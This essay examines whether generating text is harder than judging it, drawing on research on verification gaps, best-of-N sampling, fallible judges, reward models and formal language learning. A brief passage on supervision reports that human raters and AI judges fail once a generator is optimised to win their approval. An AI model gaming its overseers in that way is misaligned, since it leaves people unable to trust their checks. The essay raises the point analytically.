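# Is Generating Text in a Domain Much Harder Than Judging or Predicting It, and How Could We Tell?

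## What does it mean to say generating is harder than judging?

People who write about skill, memory or computing often claim that producing a good example of something takes far more ability than recognising one. In research on language models, this is called the generation-verification gap. Two everyday cases make it seem plausible. A learner of Spanish can follow a Spanish film with little trouble but cannot write a letter in the language. A diner can tell a good sauce from a poor one without knowing how to make either.

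Neither case quite supports the claim as it stands. The European Union and Council of Europe's *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages Self-assessment grid* (2020) puts understanding most films at B2, the fourth of its six levels, and writing a very simple personal letter at A2, the second, so the letter is the easier task on that scale. The grid rates listening and writing separately, so a learner can be much better at listening than at writing, but her trouble then comes from uneven skills. Following a film also differs from judging a letter. A fair comparison would ask her which of two Spanish letters a careful native speaker wrote. She might do badly at that, since a viewer can follow a plot from the pictures and the main words while missing every wrong verb ending.

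The diner does at least judge the same kind of thing that the cook makes. In *Politics*, Aristotle went further and held that the diner judges a dinner better than the cook does, as a steersman judges a tiller better than the carpenter. If he was right, the cook can make a dinner that the diner can't, but judges it less well, so making cannot simply be judging with something harder added.

### Tasks and standards

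Generating means producing an output in a domain from a request, without being given a candidate. Judging, which psychologists call recognition, means saying whether a given candidate is acceptable, or which of several is better. Forecasting how a panel of tasters will rate a dish counts as judging, because the dish is given. Judging is verification when some fact settles whether the candidate is correct, as with a sum. Predicting means assigning probabilities to what comes next in a text that someone wrote.

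Predicting and generating are easy to confuse. *Generating vs Recognizing* gives the example of a friend who receives a finished essay and the outline behind it. She can match the parts without much effort. If she receives only the essay, she will struggle to reproduce the outline, because many outlines would fit and the writer used only one of them. This shows that predicting is hard, though *Generating vs Recognizing* presents it as a case of generating being hard. The friend could write an outline that fits the essay without difficulty, but she would struggle to produce the same one the writer used.

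An output can also meet different standards. It is plausible if it looks right to a reader, valid if it works or is true, and good if it is of high quality. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their theory of model errors on the difference between plausible and valid outputs. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are plausible, but none is valid, because his birthday is in autumn.

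Whether generating is harder than judging can depend on the standard a reply must meet. Suppose a woman knows only that Kalai was born in autumn. To test her judging, we show her the true birthday and another date drawn at random from the rest of the year, and ask which is right. About three times in four, the other date falls outside autumn and she rejects it. Otherwise she guesses, so she scores about 88% overall. To test her generating, we first ask for a valid reply, meaning one that contains nothing false. She can say "I don't know" every time and score 100%, so generating is easier than judging. If we instead ask for a good reply, one that is true and also gives the date, she has to pick one day out of about 91, and her generating score drops to about 1%. Her judging score stays at about 88%, because the true date is still the right choice.

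Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives a similar example, a model whose only output is "I am a language model". It is hard to be valid while also covering a wide range of things worth saying, and people who claim that generating is hard usually assume that this breadth is required.

### The unit of difficulty and the source of the candidates

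"Much harder" also needs a unit. If the unit is the error rate, Kalai and colleagues have a theorem. They turn a model into a judge of its own domain by calling a string valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then test this judge on a mixture, half valid strings and half errors picked at random. The result is

generating error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ,

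where |V| is the number of valid strings and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with real text at that threshold. When both correction terms are small, the model errs at least about twice as often in generating as in judging. (The model that only says "I don't know" escapes because its δ is large.) The factor of two is less impressive than it looks. A judge who knows nothing gets half of such a test wrong, while a generator who knows nothing gets nearly everything wrong, so complete ignorance already produces a ratio of two. The theorem sets a floor, and it leaves open whether generating takes much more knowledge.

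Measuring difficulty by computation gives a different result. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. A third measure compares how much training text a model needs before it can state a fact with how much it needs before it can confirm one.

Difficulty can also be measured by how large a model a task requires. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". In one condition the model judged each word separately; in the other it had to list every word that fits. Both were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with wrong inclusions and omissions. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the score for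 judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the score for listing from 0.26 to 0.48. Even with 24 times as many parameters, the largest model listed less well than the smallest one judged.

Two details in the same paper weaken that conclusion. First, these models answered without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reason before answering, its gap shrank from 0.26 to about 0.01. Second, the models had to list every acceptable word, which is a stricter test than producing one, and people usually mean producing one when they talk about generating. So part of the gap comes from the strict standard and part from limited computation, and a report that gives only the model's size leaves out both.

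The difficulty of judging also depends on which wrong candidates are supplied. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that a model asked to check France's capital will reject "Banana" far more readily than "London". A wrong candidate in a recognition test is called a foil, and foils that resemble the right answer make the test harder. In the birthday example, if the wrong date always came from autumn as well, the woman's score would fall from 88% to 50%, the same as guessing, though she would know as much as before.

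A judge's score also depends on the proportion of wrong candidates. If nine candidates in ten are right, a judge who says "right" every time scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a judge would get by always saying "right" or always saying "wrong", whichever is higher. They also separate candidates that a user proposes from candidates that the model generated. A model is likely to judge its own mistakes to be right, so those mistakes can be especially hard for that model to tell from correct candidates.

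### How a language model predicts and writes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The open models that Davidson and colleagues studied have vocabularies of roughly 100,000 to 262,000 tokens. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of existing text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The truth and quality of a text affect the loss only to the extent that they affect what people write. The program adjusts the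 model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process over 4 to 36 trillion tokens for the models in that study.

To produce text, the model does the same calculation on a request. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. This is sampling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

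p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The operator can weight sampling towards the more likely tokens, which makes the output safer and more repetitive. During pretraining the earlier tokens always come from existing text, but during sampling they come from the model, so a mistake in the first line becomes part of the text the model has to continue. Kalai and colleagues argue against blaming the model's errors on this word-by-word procedure, because people also speak one word at a time and any distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a series of next-word steps.

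The chatbots people use are no longer pure predictors of text. They have gone through a further phase, post-training, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer or that score well on automatic checks.

The same model can also judge a candidate answer if the prompt includes it and asks for "True" or "False". Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider because a verdict is a choice between two tokens, while an answer is a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary. This difference also makes it much easier to guess a verdict correctly than an answer, which is another reason to correct for guessing.

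We can also judge answers by comparing the probabilities a model gives them. If a model gives a correct proof a probability of one in a billion and a flawed proof one in a trillion, it ranks the two correctly but will almost never write either. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. When its probabilities are used as scores, it can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

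### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Researchers have used one name for several different gaps, which Davidson and colleagues divide into at least three classes. One is the factual gap, the difference between how well a model recalls a fact and how well it recognises it. For example, a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?", though both should be easy for such a well-known fact. The gap matters more for facts that rarely appear in the training text. Davidson and colleagues chose the factual gap for their experiments because they could measure it cleanly and trace it to particular sentences in the training data.

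A computational gap arises when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. One example is finding a round trip through a network of towns and roads that visits every town exactly once, known as a Hamiltonian cycle. Anyone can check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the towns, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every network. Davidson and colleagues describe generating as provably harder for many such problems, which overstates what mathematicians have shown. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, correctly say that such problems must exist if P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture. Long arguments are similar. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats reasoning as a chain of deductions from a start to a conclusion, where the generator has to discover the whole chain and the verifier only has to check a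 proposed one.

People describe the aesthetic gap when they say they can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but could not write it. Motwani and colleagues looked for this gap in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs, and kept the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred these winners to single drafts more than half the time, even when the small model had only two stories to choose from, and its preference grew as the number of stories increased.

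This is good evidence that the small models can judge stories to some extent, but weaker evidence that writing is much harder for them than judging. Motwani and colleagues say a gap exists whenever the stories a model selects are better on average than its single drafts, and a model that judges only slightly better than chance would pass that test. "Better" also means rated higher by GPT-5.2, because there is no objective measure of how good a story is.

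A model can also show the opposite gap when its performance on each task is compared with people's. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports models that outperformed people at producing text and images but did worse than people at understanding the same kinds of output. A model could write better than people and judge worse than they do, yet still judge correctly more often than it writes well, so one model can show both this gap and the usual one.

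### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI progress rely on these distinctions. Wei argues that the asymmetry of verification has become one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, works across many kinds of task. This training requires a way to tell success from failure. A model that can already recognize good work in a field may soon produce it if a good judge is most of what it takes to train a good generator. But if generating requires much more knowledge than judging, that ability is little evidence of what the model will do next year.

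The question matters just as much for supervision, because people hope to oversee work that they could not have done themselves. That is feasible only if judging is easier than generating, a claim that AI alignment researchers dispute. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a usable verifier: its verdicts must track the truth, it must take much less effort than generating, and it must remain reliable when a generator has been trained to win its approval. According to the paper, human raters and AI judges fail the third requirement under enough optimization pressure. Everyday cases, such as a diner judging a sauce, don't reveal this problem because nobody made the sauce to fool the diner.

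Cooking also raises the question of whether a model that has learned only from text can write for a physical domain. Such a model has never tasted anything, so it cannot judge a sauce as a diner does. If generating always required that kind of judging, the model's recipes could be plausible at best. But a recipe is a text, and many cooks have tasted their food and written down what worked. Whether a model can produce valid or even good recipes from that record depends on how much the maker of a recipe needs to be able to judge food by taste. Aristotle's example of a cook who makes the dinner but judges it less well than his host is a reason not to assume the answer.

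## What does it cost to turn a judge into a generator?

Anyone who can judge can also generate, given a source of candidates and enough time. They can check candidates one by one until they find a good one, a method computer scientists call generate-and-test. For example, a diner who keeps combining ingredients at random and tasting the results will eventually make a good sauce. The time required ranges from a few seconds to many times the age of the universe.

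### The price with a perfect judge

Let p be the base rate, the share of the source's outputs that meet the chosen standard before anyone selects among them. If the tries are independent and the judge never errs, the average number of tries up to the first success is 1/p, and the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the search takes 1,000 tries on average, but the chance of success within 1,000 tries is only 63%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tries.

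Each try requires generating a candidate and judging it, and either step can take longer. A computer can fill in and check 3,000 sudoku grids in less than a second, but a cook who tastes one sauce a day would need almost three years to get through 1,000 of them. One program generated millions of burger recipes, far more than anyone could taste.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this method could improve the results of the language models of the time. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right, which is the score a perfect judge would get by choosing among the samples. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved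 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250, while the best system then available solved 43% in a single attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five tries with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one try with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

These gains are large, but they fall far short of what the formula gives for the average base rate. If every software issue had a base rate of 15.9%, 25 tries would solve about 99% of them. If every programming problem had a base rate of 0.02%, Gemma-2B would have solved 86% of them in 10,000 tries. The base rates must therefore differ greatly from problem to problem, with many close to zero. When they do, the average base rate can make the number of tries needed look much too small. Suppose half of all requests have a base rate of 1/2 and the other half 1/1,000. The average base rate is about 25%, which suggests four tries per request,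 but the actual average is 501 tries, nearly all of them on the hard half.

For some generators, the number of tries needed is too large to measure. Brown and colleagues also tested eight Pythia models on the programming problems, and none solved any of them in 10,000 tries.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the base rate is still 1 in 1,000, and the judge accepts 90% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones. This judge would score 94.5% on a test with equal numbers of good and bad candidates. But if it judges 100,000 outputs from the generator, it accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 accepted outputs, about 8%, are good.

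Accepting bad outputs does much more harm than rejecting good ones. If the judge rejects a tenth of the good outputs, the search only gets longer, from 1,000 tries to about 1,100. If it also accepts a hundredth of the bad ones, it will accept something after about 92 tries on average, and eleven times out of twelve that output will be bad. A longer search doesn't help, because the judge keeps accepting bad outputs at the same rate. For 95% of the accepted outputs to be good, the judge could accept no more than about one bad output in 21,000.

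The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable if checking a solution is far easier than generating one. That is true only if the check is also accurate enough given how rare good solutions are. A judge that accepts 1% of bad outputs works very well when half the candidates are good, but it is nearly useless when only one in 1,000 is, because most of the outputs it accepts will be bad.

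Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, and extended versions of the collections add many more. They used the original tests as the judge and the extended tests to check whether programs were actually correct. One task asks for a program that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

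Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Sampling until a program passes can't achieve an accuracy higher than the share of passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no amount of sampling would let them match it.

The same paper includes a simple model of the process, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. The generator solves 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts on the rest, which are hard. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. So a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one, and even unlimited tries would raise accuracy only from 56% to about 72%. Later tries also help less, because each failure is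 evidence that the task is hard. After one rejected program, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong programs that pass. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, it was best to stop after five tries or fewer with all four models they compared, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

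Many tasks have no tests to run, so some other method has to pick from the samples. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 mathematics problems, then tried to find the right ones by taking the most common answer, by using a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by combining the two. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the method that improved most went only from solving 40.5% of the problems to solving 41.4%. A majority vote can't find a right answer that turns up once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model didn't find such answers either, although it could have.

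Part of this failure may come from grading only the final answer. A model that guesses numbers will get some right by luck, and no judge could tell those guesses from mistakes by reading the reasoning. To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same model's solutions to easier problems, all with correct final answers, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. Luck may matter more for weaker models. Pythia-160M, which has less than a four-hundredth of the parameters of the largest model in the study, got the right answer to 0.27% of the mathematics problems with one try and 57% with 10,000 tries, but nobody checked its reasoning.

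Using several judges can help. If two judges like the one above make mistakes independently, and an output must satisfy both, the share of accepted outputs that are good rises from 8% to 89%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system built on this idea. It combines 33 judges, some of them reward models and others language models prompted to give a verdict.

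It is hard to know which judges to trust without an answer key. Weaver estimates their reliability from how often they agree. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the rate at which two of them agree depends only on how often each accepts right and wrong answers, and on the share of answers that are right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated that share from a labelled 1% of the data. With many pairs of judges, a program can then solve for each judge's reliability and weight the judges' verdicts accordingly.

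They drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average scores were:

| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Use the top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
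| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Weaver therefore achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that a perfect judge would have brought, while a simple average of ten judges achieved almost none. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for the difference between a perfect judge's score and the actual one. On their usage a large gap means that the judging is poor, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning.)

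This is much better than Brown and colleagues' result, though the two aren't directly comparable. Weaver had good candidates, since more than two-thirds of first answers were right. On harder competition problems, where few samples were correct, it had trouble picking out the correct ones. The gains also shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added judges, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

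The judging also took a lot of computation, because every answer went through more than 30 models, some as large as the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced this by training a single judge of about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's judgments. The small judge kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the generator's parameters. This suggests that judging can take a much smaller model than generating, at least within a narrow range of questions, since the small judge was trained on 80% of the questions in a set and tested on the other 20%.

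### Judging unfinished work

Suppose a task takes 20 steps with 10 options at each, only one of the 10²⁰ possible sequences works, and the judge can check only finished outputs. A generator that picks whole sequences at random needs about 10²⁰ tries on average, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion tries a second. Now suppose the judge can also check after each step whether the work so far is right. The generator can then try options for the first step until the judge accepts one, keep it, and go on to the second. It needs at most 10 checks per step, or 200 in all.

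A judge of unfinished work has to know whether it can still lead to a good result, which is often harder than knowing whether finished work is good. Most chess players recognise checkmate, but very few can tell after ten moves whether White can still force it. A cook has an advantage over a baker because she can taste a sauce at every stage, while the baker has to wait until the cake is out of the oven. But the cook still has to know how the taste will change, because a stock that is salty enough at the start will be too salty once it has boiled down.

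Complexity theory makes this distinction exact. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though no one has proved it.

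The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability. The input is a formula built from variables that can be true or false, such as

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not x or not z),

and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Checking a given choice is quick. With 100 variables, however, there are about 10³⁰ choices, and at a billion a second it would take almost 3,000 times the age of the universe to try them all.

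Suppose we had a judge that could determine whether any given formula has a solution, without giving the solution. We could use it to find one. In the example, we first set x to true. The formula then requires z to be both true and false, so the judge returns "no", and we set x to false instead. We then set y to true. The judge returns "yes" because a solution still exists, so we keep that value. We do the same for z. For a formula with 100 variables, we use the judge at most 101 times, once to check whether a solution exists and once for each variable. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction.

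The reduction doesn't make satisfiability easy, because its judge has to decide whether a partial solution can be completed. If P ≠ NP, no program can do that in polynomial time for every formula. Such a judge would make solutions easy to find, but building it is about as hard as building the generator. Checking a finished solution takes very little computation, but a judge that can only do that is little help in finding one. People who say that judging is easy usually mean checking finished solutions, but the claim that a good judge is most of a good generator requires a judge of partial ones.

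P ≠ NP would also establish difficulty only in the worst cases. Programs that solve satisfiability problems often handle formulas with many thousands of variables, because they exploit the formula's structure and use failed attempts to rule out others. Blind guessing takes about 1/p attempts, but a generator that uses information about the problem can need far fewer.

Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and much of internet security depends on this. Mathematicians haven't proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. Here too, a judge of partial work would remove the difficulty. If it could detect whether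 the number has a factor between 2 and any limit we choose, we could halve the range with each check and find the smaller prime in about 3,300 checks.

The difficulty also depends on what the request fixes in advance. Producing a large number together with its prime factors is easy if you can choose the primes first and multiply them, but hard if the number is given.

Language models raise a similar problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that computing the probability a model gives to a particular response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. Choosing the likeliest token at each step doesn't always find it, because a likely first token may lead only to unlikely responses. This method is guaranteed to find the most likely response if that response has a probability above one half.

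### Paying for the search once

Generate-and-test repeats the search for every new request, but training can do much of the searching in advance. A developer draws many outputs on a set of practice requests, keeps the ones the judge prefers, and adjusts the generator to make similar outputs more probable. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and users will make a million requests. Searching separately for each request would take a billion tries, while training on 10,000 practice requests with 3,000 tries each takes 30 million. If the generator learns to produce outputs the judge prefers on new requests too, it then needs only about one try for each.

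Huang and colleagues worked out how many samples this takes when the model is its own judge and scores each response by the probability it assigns to the whole response. They call the process sharpening. In its simplest form, the model writes N responses to each practice prompt, and the developer trains it on the most probable one. The number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p over the prompts, where p is the probability of the likeliest response, and with 1/ε², where ε is the share of prompts on which the trained model may still fail. They proved that no method that only samples and scores a fixed number of responses per prompt can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The sampling that grows with 1/p is therefore still necessary, but it happens during training instead of when the model is used. If the model never produces a good response during practice, as with the Pythia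 models on programming problems, there is nothing to train on.

There are ways around this limit. Huang and colleagues show that drawing more samples for harder prompts reduces the dependence on ε. They also show that a method that seeks out unusual responses can avoid the 1/p sample requirement when the set of possible generators has a suitable structure. A developer can also train in stages. If the first round raises the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the second needs a tenth as many samples.

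Sharpening can't add information the model lacks, and it helps only where the model's most likely responses are also its best. That was often the case in the experiments. Sampling 50 responses and keeping the most likely one often gave more accurate answers than choosing the most likely token at each step, and a model trained on the selected responses kept some of the benefit.

More commonly, the judge has to be learned as well. Developers collect pairs of outputs, ask people which they prefer, train a reward model on the answers, and then train the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this method works better than adjusting the generator directly to favour the preferred outputs. It seems it shouldn't, since the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences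 than its training data. They prove that under ideal conditions, when the reward model and the generator can represent the same set of preferences, both methods give the same result.

Their explanation is that a judge is often simpler than a generator that would satisfy it, and simpler things take fewer examples to learn. In their maze example, a model that judges routes has to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, and a few examples can show that. To generate routes directly from examples, a model has to learn which way to turn at every point in the maze. Once it has learned the rule for judging routes, it can work out the turns by trying routes and checking them against the rule, which takes computation but no more examples.

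Swamy and colleagues compared training a model to summarize Reddit posts directly on preference data with training it through a reward model. Both approaches started from the same model and used the same preference data and training method. In the reward-model approach, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries more often than those from direct training, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of data varied. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

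If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than generating. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. When the summaries were only two words long, the detour gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written one. To judge by that standard, a model has to know the human summary, and if it knows that, it can write it out.

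The two-word result is the weaker evidence, because such short summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. That objection doesn't apply to the ROUGE-L result, since further direct training still raised the score slightly. All of these results come from one task and fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation held up in the tests, and did so better than the alternatives.

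Their analysis also explains why direct training is the harder route. Suppose a judge gives every finished text a score r. The value of choosing a particular next token is then

Q = log Σ exp(r),

where the sum runs over every finished text that begins with the text so far followed by that token. A generator that chooses each token with probability proportional to exp(Q) will produce finished texts with probability proportional to exp(r), so high-scoring texts come up most often. Q is therefore a judge of unfinished work, like the lock that clicks, and anyone who has it already has the generator. Computing it exactly is the problem. In the task with 20 steps and 10 options, the sum for each option at the first step has 10¹⁹ terms. Direct training has to learn Q from examples, whereas the detour learns r and lets practice supply an approximation to Q.

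Training against a judge also passes on the judge's mistakes. The judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, and 1 in 1,000 outputs is good. If a generator learned to imitate the accepted outputs, about 8% of its own outputs would be good. If the judge's mistakes were random, a second round of training would raise that to 89% and a third to above 99%. But mistakes are often systematic, like those of the tests that contained only whole numbers. If the judge accepts the same bad outputs every time, further rounds remove none of them, and the share of good outputs stays at about 8%.

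## Can a system generate well without being able to judge?

The methods in the last section build a generator out of a judge. Many generators contain no such judge, and some produce only valid outputs in domains where a general judge is impossible.

For example, it is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running for ever. A single instruction to print "hello" is enough. But no program can correctly judge, for every program it might receive, whether that program halts. If one could, we could write a second program that uses it to get the verdict on itself and then does the opposite, running for ever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if the verdict is "runs for ever". Either verdict would be wrong, so the first program can't exist.

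Nobody today can judge whether some quite short programs will ever halt. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been unable to settle the conjecture since 1742.

Generating is easier here because the generator chooses which program to write, while the judge must assess any program it is given. Whoever writes the "hello" program can judge that program, but she needs to understand only a small part of the domain because she can limit herself to writing programs within it.

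This advantage exists only when many outputs are acceptable. If a request has exactly one right answer, as a sum does, anyone who can reliably produce that answer can also judge any candidate by comparing the two. A cook who makes one good soup can't judge other soups that way, because a soup can differ from hers and still be good.

### Grammars

A formal grammar is a list of rules for building strings, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". A program generates a string by starting from "sentence" and applying rules until only words are left. It judges a string by parsing it, which means finding out whether any sequence of rules would have produced it.

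In the preprint *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, the independent researcher Romain Peyrichou (2026) compares the time needed to generate a string with the time needed to parse one. Free generation takes time in proportion to the number of rules applied. Parsing time depends on the kind of grammar. For a string of length n, it grows in proportion to n for regular grammars (the simplest kind), n³ for context-free grammars, and n⁶ for some of the richer grammars that linguists use. For a string of 50 words, that means roughly 50, 125,000 and 16 billion steps. If a grammar's rules are unrestricted, there may be no program that can decide for every string whether the grammar allows it.

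These parsing figures match the standard ones for the usual methods, but two of Peyrichou's figures for generating are wrong. He says that deriving a specified string from a context-free grammar takes exponential time, but this is the same task as parsing the string, which takes n³ time. He also treats free generation as easy for context-sensitive grammars, in which a rule may apply only next to certain symbols. A program using such a grammar can reach a dead end where no rule applies, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a grammar produces any finished string.

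His main point still holds after these corrections. A parser always works under a constraint, because its input is fixed, while a generator does so only if the task imposes one. With such a constraint, generating can be as hard as parsing. Anyone can write down 100 trues and falses, but if the values must also satisfy a given formula, the task becomes the satisfiability problem described in the last section.

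Peyrichou also cites ambiguity as a difficulty for the parser. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two structures, and the speaker knows which one she meant. A sentence with three phrases like "with the telescope" can have 14 structures, and one with ten can have 58,786. This ambiguity makes a sentence harder to understand, but a listener needs to find only one structure to judge that it is grammatical.

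### Learning from valid examples

Generating can also be easier than judging for a learner that has only examples and doesn't know the rules. Suppose it knows that a language, which here means a set of strings, contains either every possible string or only those of even length. It sees a long series of examples, all of even length. It can safely write new strings of even length, because they belong to the language either way. But it can't tell whether a string of odd length belongs, however many even-length examples it has seen.

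*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses this pair of languages as a simple case and proves a much more general result. Its setting comes from Mark Gold, who described language learning as a game in 1967. An opponent picks a language from an infinite list that the learner also has, then shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner sees no examples from outside the language and gets no feedback. After each string it guesses the language, and it wins if all its guesses are right from some point on. Gold proved that for many simple lists no learner can be sure of winning.

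In one example, the possible answers are all evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers that either start at some number and go up for ever or extend for ever in both directions. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names "the numbers from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner names "the numbers from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. Continued for ever, this process lists every whole number, so the correct answer is the sequence of all whole numbers, but the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely many times.

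In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version, the learner only has to write a new string from the language, which is easy with this list. Once it has seen 7 and 10, it can write 13, 16, 19 and so on. These numbers belong to the sequence whether the true spacing is 3 or 1, and whether or not the sequence continues below 7.

Sometimes the examples seen so far don't guarantee that any new string is valid. Suppose the opponent can add any finite set of stray numbers to an evenly spaced sequence that increases forever. However many numbers the learner has seen, they could all be strays. The learner can still take the two largest and continue with the same spacing. This always gives a valid answer once the opponent has shown all the strays and two larger numbers from the sequence, though the learner can't tell when that has happened.

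Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a successful strategy exists for every collection of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner considers more and more of the languages in order and discards any that lacks a string it has seen. Of the rest, it keeps a language only if that language lies entirely inside every earlier one that it hasn't discarded, so each kept language lies inside the one kept before it. The true language is eventually kept for good. From then on, the innermost kept language is either the true one or a part of it, so the learner can safely write from it without knowing which language is true.

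The learner can judge to some extent, since the proof assumes that it can check whether any string belongs to any language on the list, but it isn't told which of those languages is the true one. The guarantee is also weak in practice, because it sets no limit on how many mistakes the learner makes before it succeeds, and nobody can tell when the mistakes have stopped. The innermost language may also keep shrinking, so the learner can end up writing from a very narrow part of the true language.

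Other researchers have asked whether a generator can avoid this loss of breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) find that generating becomes harder when the outputs must cover the language, and under some definitions of coverage it is as hard as identifying the language. Tolerating mistakes makes generating easier. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that a generator allowed to keep making mistakes forever, even vanishingly rarely, can handle some collections of languages that no generator limited to a finite number of mistakes can handle.

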